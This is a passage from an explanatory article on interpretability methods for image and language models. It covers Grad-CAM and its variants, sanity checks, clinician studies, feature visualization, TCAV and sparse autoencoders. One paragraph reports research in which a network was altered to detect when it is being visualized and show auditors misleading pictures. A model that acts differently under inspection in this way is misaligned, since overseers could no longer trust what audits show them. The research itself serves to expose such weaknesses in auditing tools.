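3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i,j).
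4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them all together: Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j).
5. Set any negative values to zero.
6. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, stretch it to the size of the image and lay it on top.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, while its grids still preserve position. They removed negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image, and without this step the maps spread beyond the object. The procedure takes one forward pass through the network and part of one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than covering parts of the image one at a time and running the network on each altered copy.

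Removing the negative values hides from the user any evidence against the diagnosis. Rescaling makes the brightest cell of every map equally bright, so the map for a score of 0.05 can look as vivid as the map for a score of 0.93.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The network gave "boxer" and "tiger cat" probabilities of practically zero, but Grad-CAM's maps for those two classes still marked the dog and the cat accurately. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a strength, because the method withstands tampering with the image. The result also means that a clear map for a disease is no evidence that the classifier detected the disease.

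### How averaging can mark the wrong place

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces a single 2 × 2 feature map, followed by one fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell. The gradients are then equal to those weights.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | +3 | 0.5 | +3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
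| Bottom right | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The top left cell raises the score by 3 and the bottom right cell lowers it by 1. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and multiplies every activation by 0.5. Both cells come out equally bright. A radiologist looking at this map would think the bottom right corner contributed to the flag, although it actually lowered the score.

If the gradient at the bottom right were −5, the map would be blank. The average would be −0.5, so both cells would come out negative and step 5 would set them to zero, even though the top left cell would still be raising the score by 3.

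Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed a simple fix. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. The last column of the table shows the result. Its entries sum to 2, which is exactly what the image contributed to the score. Once the negative value is removed, only the top left cell is marked.

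Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes no problem at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer. Every cell in a feature map counts equally towards the pooled average, so every cell has the same gradient, wₖ/Z, and averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps in this case. DenseNet-121 ends this way, but VGG-16 doesn't. Anyone evaluating a vendor's heatmaps should therefore ask how the network ends and which layer the maps came from.

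HiResCAM has limits too. Draelos and Carin's guarantee that it marks only locations the network used holds when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. VGG-16 has three, with non-linear functions between them, so multiplying activations by gradients gives only an approximation. The guarantee also applies only to cells in the last convolutional layer, not the pixels beneath them. Each cell draws on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers, so a tube just outside the bright patch could have contributed to it.

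On photographs of everyday objects, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and smoother than HiResCAM's. One of their Grad-CAM maps suggests that the network recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM shows that it also used other parts of the picture. Grad-CAM's map is more plausible in this case, though less faithful. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) compares the same two methods on three-dimensional chest scans, where Grad-CAM has to average over depth as well as height and width. It attributes the cases in which Grad-CAM highlights the wrong location to this averaging.

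### How the inventors tested trust

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether their maps help people trust the better of two models. They showed 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older network. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.1 out of 100 on the test images, compared with 69.2 for AlexNet. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly. For each pair of maps, the workers rated which model seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16.

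The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation, an older method that traces the score back to individual pixels and produces something like a line drawing of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture to add fine detail. The workers did not rate plain Grad-CAM maps.

This experiment is a better test than a trust questionnaire about a single model. The two networks differed in quality but gave identical answers, so the workers' preference for the better one must have come from the maps. But the experiment compared only one pair of networks, and VGG-16 may just produce tidier maps. To rule that out, researchers would need a pair in which the less accurate network produces the tidier maps. The workers also never had to decide whether to accept an answer, and the experiment left out every image that either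 network got wrong, so it didn't test whether the maps help people notice errors.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) introduced a variant of Grad-CAM that covers more of the object. In Grad-CAM, a pattern that occupies few cells gets a small average gradient and fades from the heatmap. In the paper's example, three feature maps with 15, 4 and 2 active cells out of 80 receive weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Grad-CAM++ reweights the positive gradients so that all three patterns count equally. It still gives each feature map a single weight, so it would mark both cells in the 2 × 2 example, as Grad-CAM does.

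Chattopadhyay and colleagues then showed 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning 250 photographs, each with an unlabelled Grad-CAM map and an unlabelled Grad-CAM++ map. On average, each participant's 250 votes went 109.69 to Grad-CAM++, 56.08 to Grad-CAM and 84.23 to "same". They call this strong evidence that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the model.

Participants chose the map that best described the object in the image. This tested plausibility, and people could do it without knowing that a model was involved. If a network had recognized a snake from its head alone, the faithful map would mark only the head, but participants would probably prefer one that covered the whole snake. The photographs also came from the five categories that the network classified best, so even if the maps increased trust, the study can't show that they would have increased it less for a worse model.

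Neither experiment measured reliance, and neither checked whether the maps participants preferred were true of the model.

### Checks on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that needs no participants. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and made the maps again. They also made maps for a network trained on images with randomly assigned labels. Neither network has learned anything about what the images show. If either network's maps look as convincing as the original network's, such maps can't reveal much about what the original network learned.

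According to Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM passed these tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Nie and colleagues suggested that guided backpropagation failed because it partly reconstructs the input image. Its pictures look sensible because they resemble the photograph.

This undermines the experiment with 54 workers, because they were rating Guided Grad-CAM pictures. The workers may still have noticed a real difference between the two networks, since their pictures did differ. But such pictures can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing, so it is harder to rule out that VGG-16 just produces better-looking pictures.

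A method can pass the randomization tests and still produce wrong maps, because the tests detect maps that ignore the network's weights but not maps that depend on the weights in the wrong way. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose random weights change the gradients of +3 and −1 to −2 and +1. The average becomes −0.25 and the map goes blank. Grad-CAM passes because the map has changed, even though the original map was wrong about the bottom right cell. A method that always marked the *least* important regions would also pass.

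A more demanding check is to cover part of the image and see whether the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this patch by patch on 2,510 images and compared the results with each kind of map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and Grad-CAM also outperformed the other existing methods they tried. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than its predecessors. That may be right, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak, partly because a photograph with a blank patch is unlike anything the network saw in training.

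Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the highlighted regions and darkening the rest. On one large set of photographs, the network's confidence in its answer fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. This comparison favours maps that highlight more of the image. A map that marked the entire image would cause no drop, even though it wouldn't show which regions mattered to the network's answer.

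All these checks compare the map with the model. A user also needs to notice when the map reveals a problem, which is hardest when she doesn't know what to look for. In the most encouraging example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the balanced set rose to 90%.

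The maps were useful here, but this was an easy case. A hairstyle obviously shouldn't decide who is a doctor, and hair occupies its own region of the picture. The researchers also had the misclassified pictures to confirm their suspicion, and could test it by retraining the model. If a chest X-ray classifier relied on the overall contrast that one hospital's machine produces, there would be no particular region to mark. The map would still have to be brightest somewhere, and that might well be over the lungs, so a radiologist unaware of the problem would have no reason to suspect it.

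### What people do with heatmaps

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can judge a classifier from its heatmaps. Their analysis covers 166 graduates in information and communication technology, who each saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three images of one category, such as ostriches, with their heatmaps. They then estimated what percentage of images in that category the classifier gets right, and predicted whether it would be right on six new images.

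| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM was the best of the three, though its lead over guided backpropagation on the new images could be due to chance. Participants' trust in the classifier and satisfaction with the maps did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown Grad-CAM's advantage.

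Grad-CAM's advantage is small, however, and Kares and colleagues describe the predictions overall as only slightly better than chance. The classifier, ResNet-50, gets roughly three-quarters of such images right, so depending on the 12 categories, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "right" could have made fewer mistakes than the participants did. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. Part of Grad-CAM's lead might also come from its presentation, because it was laid over the clearly visible original image, while the LIME version was faint and guided backpropagation had no background.

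People seem to have had trouble judging whether the network would be right, even with an accurate map of the image regions it used. Unfaithful averaging probably doesn't explain these results, because ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, which would make Grad-CAM maps from its last convolutional layer exact in the sense described above.

Kares and colleagues also scored the maps on seven mathematical measures of quality. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of them, even though it fails the randomization tests. On some of the measures, participants' estimates tended to be less accurate for maps with better scores. Developers who choose a map by its scores can't assume that users will understand it better.

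By count, studies with clinicians are more positive. In the 2026 review, which covers all kinds of explanation, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it, and 23 of 34 reported better decisions. One survey of 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for both understandability and trust. But 33 of the review's 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers judged about 60% of them to be at high risk of bias.

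In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images from 24 patients, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which cut errors from about 30 per 912 images to about one, and they read about 25% faster. The brightest point on the map fell inside the lesion 91% of the time. The few lesions that the maps missed or marked too faintly were mostly very small or low in contrast.

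The radiologists always saw the maps on their second reading. Nady and colleagues don't mention an interval between the readings or a random order, so some of the gain in accuracy and speed may come from having seen the images before. There was also no reading with the classifier's answer but no map, and a bright spot on a nodule practically reveals the answer. The classifier made only 7 errors on its 912 test images, so a radiologist who copied its answers would have scored about 99.2%. Radiologists did very well on a second reading with help from an excellent classifier, but the study can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the answer.

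The maps may still have helped. Finding a small nodule in a CT scan is partly a search task, and a map that shows where to look makes the answer easier to check, just as a highlighted route makes the solution to a maze easier to check. The chest X-ray study in the first section is better evidence for this, because radiologists who searched with heatmaps outperformed a comparison group given only the AI's output.

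Other studies that measure the effect of the heatmap separately from that of the prediction have been less favourable. The neurosurgeons in the first section got no statistically significant benefit from a heatmap once they had the AI's prediction. According to the review, 31% of the decisions they changed because of the explanations were changed for the worse. In another study, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with colour-coded heatmaps than with the predictions alone. In a third, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the help they received became more detailed, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location.

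Two studies tested Grad-CAM with real patients and got different results. In one, an emergency department gave 45 physicians a COVID-19 chest X-ray classifier with heatmaps to use during their normal work. The classifier was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They ignored the predictions as well as the heatmaps, so the result may have more to do with emergency departments than with heatmaps. The other study, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis.

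Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, and both used designs meant to make clinicians stop and compare alternatives, such as presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis. Of the other four, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

The reviewers also discuss a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, that they had to leave out of their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical details. Because people made these heatmaps, the flaws of Grad-CAM can't explain the result. In a separate eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

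The 2023 *JAMA* experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in the first section, found that biased models could mislead clinicians despite heatmaps meant to reveal the bias. Unlike the people in the doctor-and-nurse example, the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient rather than debug a classifier, and they had no set of misclassified cases to compare.

Ten radiologists who tried several kinds of heatmap on prostate scans reported low trust in them and found them hard to interpret, mainly because they thought the maps marked the wrong places. The review's tables list this as a negative result for explanations, but if the maps were as inaccurate as the radiologists thought, their distrust was warranted.

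### Where, but not what or why

A faithful heatmap shows the radiologist which part of the scan the score came from. This is useful if she can check that part herself, or if the bright patch is on something that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a label in the corner of the X-ray. When the patch covers several things, she has to guess which one affected the score.

The flagged scan from the first section shows that no amount of care in reading the map can fix this. Feature map 1 responds to drains, with a weight of 2, and feature map 2 to displaced lung edges, with a weight of 1.5. Suppose each map has four cells and that the tube and the lung edge fall in the same one. The activation for the tube is 7.2 and the activation for the lung edge is 0.4. (Averaged over the four cells, these give the values of h₁ and h₂ in the first section, 1.8 and 0.1.) The value of the heatmap in that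 cell is

2 × 7.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 14.4 + 0.6 = 15

and zero everywhere else. Nearly all of the 15 comes from the tube.

A second patient has no drainage tube but an obviously collapsed lung. The activation for the tube is 0 and the activation for the lung edge is 10, so the value in the cell is 1.5 × 10 = 15. Both patients get a score of 0.93 and the same heatmap, although the classifier flagged the first because of a tube and was right about the second for a good reason, the lung edge. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce this same map, and it is perfectly faithful in both cases.

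The heatmap also doesn't show why the pattern raises the score. The chest tube raises it because chest tubes and pneumothorax appeared together in the training data, and the heatmap covers only one scan.

Researchers sometimes claim more than a heatmap can support. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) state that they did not interpret their Grad-CAM maps as causal explanations. But they also write that the maps let them verify that the model focuses on biologically relevant features, such as the shape of the nucleus, and not on artefacts. A bright patch over the nucleus is consistent with the model using its shape, but the patch would look the same if the model were responding to the colour of the stain.

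In the example of the two patients, the network had separate numbers for the tube and the lung edge, but adding the feature maps together to make the heatmap removed the distinction.

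## Naming the features inside a model

One remedy is to keep the numbers separate and name each one. The radiologist would then see a short list, such as "chest drain 1.8, displaced lung edge 0.1", instead of a bright patch, and could tell the first patient from the second at a glance.

Someone has to work out names for activations after training, because training doesn't supply them. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, that researchers take to stand for one concept. To name a feature, they usually collect or create the inputs that activate it most strongly, look for what these have in common, and choose a name. The software then reports that name whenever the feature fires, meaning that its value on a new input is above zero or some other threshold.

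A direction assigns a multiplier to each neuron. Its strength in a scan is the sum of each neuron's activation times that neuron's multiplier. For example, in a scan with h₁ = 1.8 and h₂ = 0.1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.16. A single neuron is the special case in which one multiplier is 1 and the rest are 0.

A feature's name is based on a handful of inputs, but the user will apply it to every input she sees. Even if the name is correct, finding out whether the feature affected the output requires a different kind of test.

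### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization creates the inputs from scratch. The software starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the chosen neuron's activation with respect to every pixel. It nudges each pixel in whichever direction raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, a is the activation and η is a small step size. Used alone, this method tends to produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking ones. The results may therefore be readable partly because of the constraints rather than the network.

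The attraction of a synthetic image is that it should contain only what the neuron responds to, while a photograph contains other things too. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show whether a neuron responds to the eye or to the face. A researcher trying to name h₁ from X-rays would have the same trouble with drains and collapsed lungs.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested such synthetic images on people. Participants saw images for one feature map of Inception V1, an image classifier, and then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. With synthetic images, they were right 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With the baseline, ordinary photographs that activate the same feature map, they were right 92% of the time,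 and were also faster and more confident. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result. People who knew such networks well did no better than people who didn't.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different spot. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images and about two-thirds of the time with synthetic images. Photographs helped just as much as synthetic images.

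Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a fault in the kind of test that Borowski and colleagues used. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they ran a version of it with two networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking. These carry little information about the feature, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, because they could rule out one of the new photographs by working out what the feature was *not* about. Borowski and colleagues' scores of 82% and 92% therefore probably overstate how well people understood the features. But elimination doesn't explain the whole gap between those two scores. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw only a single strongly activating image, with no contrasting image, and they still did better with a photograph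 (73%) than with a synthetic image (65%).

The fault also affects comparisons between models. An earlier study rated ResNet-50 as easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%, but the order reverses when each network is measured from its own baseline.

A picture can also misrepresent a neuron in ways that tests of the picture's clarity would miss. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being generated to visualize a neuron. The two are easy to tell apart, and the detector was right 99.49% of the time. The altered neuron still responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a doughnut because the circuit switches to another neuron during visualization. Rearranging the pictures for the entire last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only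 from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical pictures without reducing accuracy.

A company could in principle use such a circuit to get a model past an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that will ever be realistic. Their finding about ordinary networks matters more for everyday use. They report that these networks process visualizations along largely different paths from photographs. If a visualization of a "cat" neuron explained how the network handles cats, feeding it back in should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. A visualization may therefore show what would activate a neuron most strongly without showing what the neuron does on real scans.

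These results are several years old, and the pictures have improved since. *VITAL* (2025) describes a method that makes images more like natural ones, and 58 people found its images easier to match to words and to describe without a hint. This makes the pictures easier to read, but the network can still process a readable picture along the wrong path. Researchers have also largely stopped relying on synthetic images alone. In their own experiments, Colin and colleagues show participants one synthetic image, made with a method from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), next to nine photographs with heatmaps.

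*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large study with human participants in which neither bigger models nor bigger training sets made individual units easier to understand.

### Starting from the concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts with a named concept and looks for the corresponding feature in the model. To find "striped" inside an image classifier, a researcher collects striped images and random ones, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

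The next step is to see whether the class score responds to that direction. For an image x and a class score s, the directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇s(x) · v

where ∇s(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations. S(x) is the rate at which the score would change if the activations moved slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive:

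TCAV score = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

If moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 90%. The size of the increase doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on 90 pictures ranks above one with a large positive effect on 60. Researchers compare the result with scores from vectors trained on random images, because a meaningless direction can get a high score by chance.

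This lets a doctor ask about a concept in her own vocabulary, without waiting for it to appear. But the vector represents whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept she meant.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumothorax classifier uses the displaced lung edge. A researcher collects scans with a displaced edge and scans without one. Most of the patients in the first set also have a drain, so the sets differ in both respects, and the vector comes out as v = (0.8, 0.6), with the larger part pointing towards h₁, the drain. Suppose also that this classifier ignores lung edges altogether, so its gradient is (2, 0) on every scan. Then

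S(x) = 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.6

on every scan, and the TCAV score for "displaced lung edge" is a perfect 100%. If drains had been equally common in both sets, the vector would have been close to (0, 1) and the derivative close to zero. The classifier would be the same in both cases, and only the choice of example scans would have changed the answer.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive score may come from entangled concepts of this sort. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, demonstrates the problem with versions of a computer-generated set of coloured shapes in which the association between red and triangular grows stronger. Position causes a similar problem. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector encodes "stripes on the left", which a map of the vector can reveal. Nicolson also could not find vectors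 in two different layers that had the same effect on the network, so one concept can get different scores in different layers.

*Explaining Explainability* recommends making vectors at several layers, checking that related concepts are related in the expected way, and mapping which parts of the image each vector responds to. For the hospital, the second check would compare the "lung edge" vector with a "drain" vector. In the example above, their similarity would be 0.8, where 1 means identical, which should concern anyone who plans to use the vectors to tell the two concepts apart.

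### Learning a dictionary of features

TCAV can find only concepts that someone has chosen to test for. Examining neurons one by one avoids this limit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

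It has two parts. The encoder turns the list of activations a into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of a, which mathematicians write as â:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The W's and b's are numbers set in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

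loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes all feature activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. A TopK autoencoder drops this penalty and keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input.

A toy case with two activations shows a possible effect of this trade. A patient with a drain and a large collapse has h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4.2. The SAE could use one feature for drains, with direction (1, 0), and one for lung edges, with direction (0, 1). The reconstruction is then exact and the feature values add up to 7.2, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 7.2 = 0.72. The SAE could instead use a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The reconstruction is then (3, 4) and the squared error is 0.04, so the loss is 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54.

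The second solution has a lower loss. If drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together, training may well produce a single feature for "collapsed lung with a drain in it", which merges the two things that the radiologist wanted to separate. The loss is lower for shorter descriptions, and nothing in it refers to medicine or to what people find meaningful. Researchers hope that short descriptions will match human concepts often enough.

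In one of the studies below, SAEs for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, turn 768 activations into as many as 12,288 features. SAEs for newer models can have a million features, too many for people to name by hand. Developers instead give a language model passages that activate a feature, with the activating words marked, and the model writes a label. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

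### Testing whether the label fits

A feature in a language model might be labeled "harmful requests" and tested on 1,000 passages, 200 of which are harmful requests. In this example, the feature fires on 60 of those 200 and on 20 of the other 800.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the label | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Doesn't fit | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

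The label's precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the label, 60/80 = 75%. Its sensitivity is the share of passages fitting the label on which the feature fires, 60/200 = 30%.

Before looking at the feature, a user would put the chance that a passage is a harmful request at 20%. If the feature fires, the chance rises to 75%, which is useful. If it doesn't fire, the chance falls only to 140/920, or about 15%, so she has learned almost nothing. She may still feel reassured, because a display that shows "harmful requests" when the feature fires seems to imply that there are none when it doesn't. The radiologist would have the same problem with a feature named "chest drain". If its sensitivity were 30%, its failure to fire would be a poor reason to think that no tube had influenced the score.

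The naming procedure tends to hide this problem. People and language models choose a label by reading inputs on which the feature fires, so they see the left-hand column of the table but not the 140 passages that the feature missed.

EleutherAI uses the same kind of counts but treats the label as a prediction of when the feature will fire. Under that definition, the 75% is recall and the 30% is precision, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which definition each one uses. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word *stop*" is too broad and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. It found that labels written from only the strongest activations tended to be too narrow and did worse on the rest of the feature's activity than labels written from examples across the whole range.

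Labels that are too broad are harder to catch. In a common test, a second language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. If the non-activating passages are random text, few of them will fit the label, so a label that is too broad will still seem accurate. EleutherAI had a model write new passages to fit each label, and for a significant fraction of labels, none of the passages activated the feature.

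Some features have no sensible label of this kind. EleutherAI examined one that fires on scattered function words and punctuation marks. The labelling model could not interpret it until it was given the words that the feature makes more likely to come next, which were "she", "her" and similar words.

### How often features stay silent

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without relying on labels. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the ten also activated it. In a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that a standard automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

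Annotators checked whether the new passages were just bad imitations by comparing them with the originals, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Most of the failures were therefore on text that people couldn't tell apart from text that activated the feature.

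The 82 features are only 6% of those with good scores, which is less alarming than the abstract's phrase "many interpretable features" suggests. But the figure probably understates the problem for users. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely to test and those that needed a longer stretch of text. Rare features, such as one for an unusual complication, may be the ones a user most wants. The test passages were also written to imitate the examples closely, while a user has only the label, which may cover far more. In early trials, adding the automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

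Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and the same decline appeared in seven types of SAE. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A feature for "maths" may not activate on a passage about algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra. A user who sees that "maths" is inactive could easily think the model has missed the topic when it hasn't.

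Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK autoencoders. They counted a feature as sensitive if it fired on a text and still fired on a paraphrase with the same meaning. In a TopK autoencoder, only the k highest-scoring features fire, so a feature can stop firing because others now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed. In one case, with k = 128, a feature ranked 128th on the original text, just inside the cutoff, but fell to 155th on a paraphrase and no longer fired.

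Features closest to the cutoff dropped out most often, in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Rarer features (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) tended to be near the cutoff. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k, and averaged the sensitivity of these rarer features.

| k | Sensitivity | | Dictionary size | Sensitivity |
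|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | | 12,288 | 0.570 |

Huang and colleagues found that allowing more features to be active per input made the rarer ones less reliable, and that the size of the dictionary hardly mattered. Tian and colleagues found that size does matter, and that dictionaries with more active features per input have slightly higher average sensitivity. The two teams used different models, ranges of dictionary size and tests. Huang and colleagues also average each text into a single activation vector before testing it, while their autoencoders learn from individual words. It isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results, so a developer would do better to measure sensitivity on the dictionary at hand than to rely on either result.

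Huang and colleagues also tried to raise sensitivity by adding a term to the training loss that keeps a feature's score on the paraphrase above those of the competitors just below the cutoff. On held-out texts, the sensitivity of rarer features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Those features still failed to activate on more than four in ten paraphrases. The added term helped a little with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and not at all with Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2 may therefore be a bad case, though the Gemma dictionaries scored only about 0.65. They also note that some features may respond to wording rather than meaning, in which case they should stop activating when the text is paraphrased.

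Colin and colleagues tested image features with people instead of paraphrases. They trained SAEs on six image models and showed participants the features that mattered most to each model's predictions. Some participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought the feature would fire, and others described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the model, so people could learn quite a lot about these features from nine photographs, a synthetic image and some heatmaps. Features that fire in a small area were the easiest.

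Participants' confidence was a poor guide, though. They felt surest about the features of DINOv2 (an average of 3.68 out of 5), yet that model ranked last both for clicks and for how well people's descriptions agreed. Someone who names a feature from its top images can feel certain about a name that another careful person would not have chosen.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

Retraining an SAE can also change the feature names even if the model hasn't changed. Training starts from random numbers, and any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well with few features has a low loss. In the toy case above, the loss is 0.72 with separate features for drains and lung edges and 0.54 with the merged feature, which isn't a big difference. With thousands of features, training runs might differ in whether they merge the two concepts.

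Huang and colleagues trained several autoencoders for each setting and found that the average sensitivity of rarer features was much the same from run to run. But two autoencoders can have the same average sensitivity without learning the same features. As Tian and colleagues put it, SAE features, unlike neurons, are learned approximations of a model rather than parts of it.

A vendor who retrains the dictionary therefore changes the explanations a hospital sees, even if the classifier and its scores stay the same. "Chest drain" might disappear from the display because no feature in the new dictionary corresponds to it. A vendor can avoid some of these problems by keeping one dictionary fixed while the classifier is in use and retesting every label after any change.

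### Named features against ordinary probes

A developer who only wants to tell users whether one particular concept is present may not need a dictionary. They can instead collect labelled examples and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The linear classifier in TCAV is an example of a probe.

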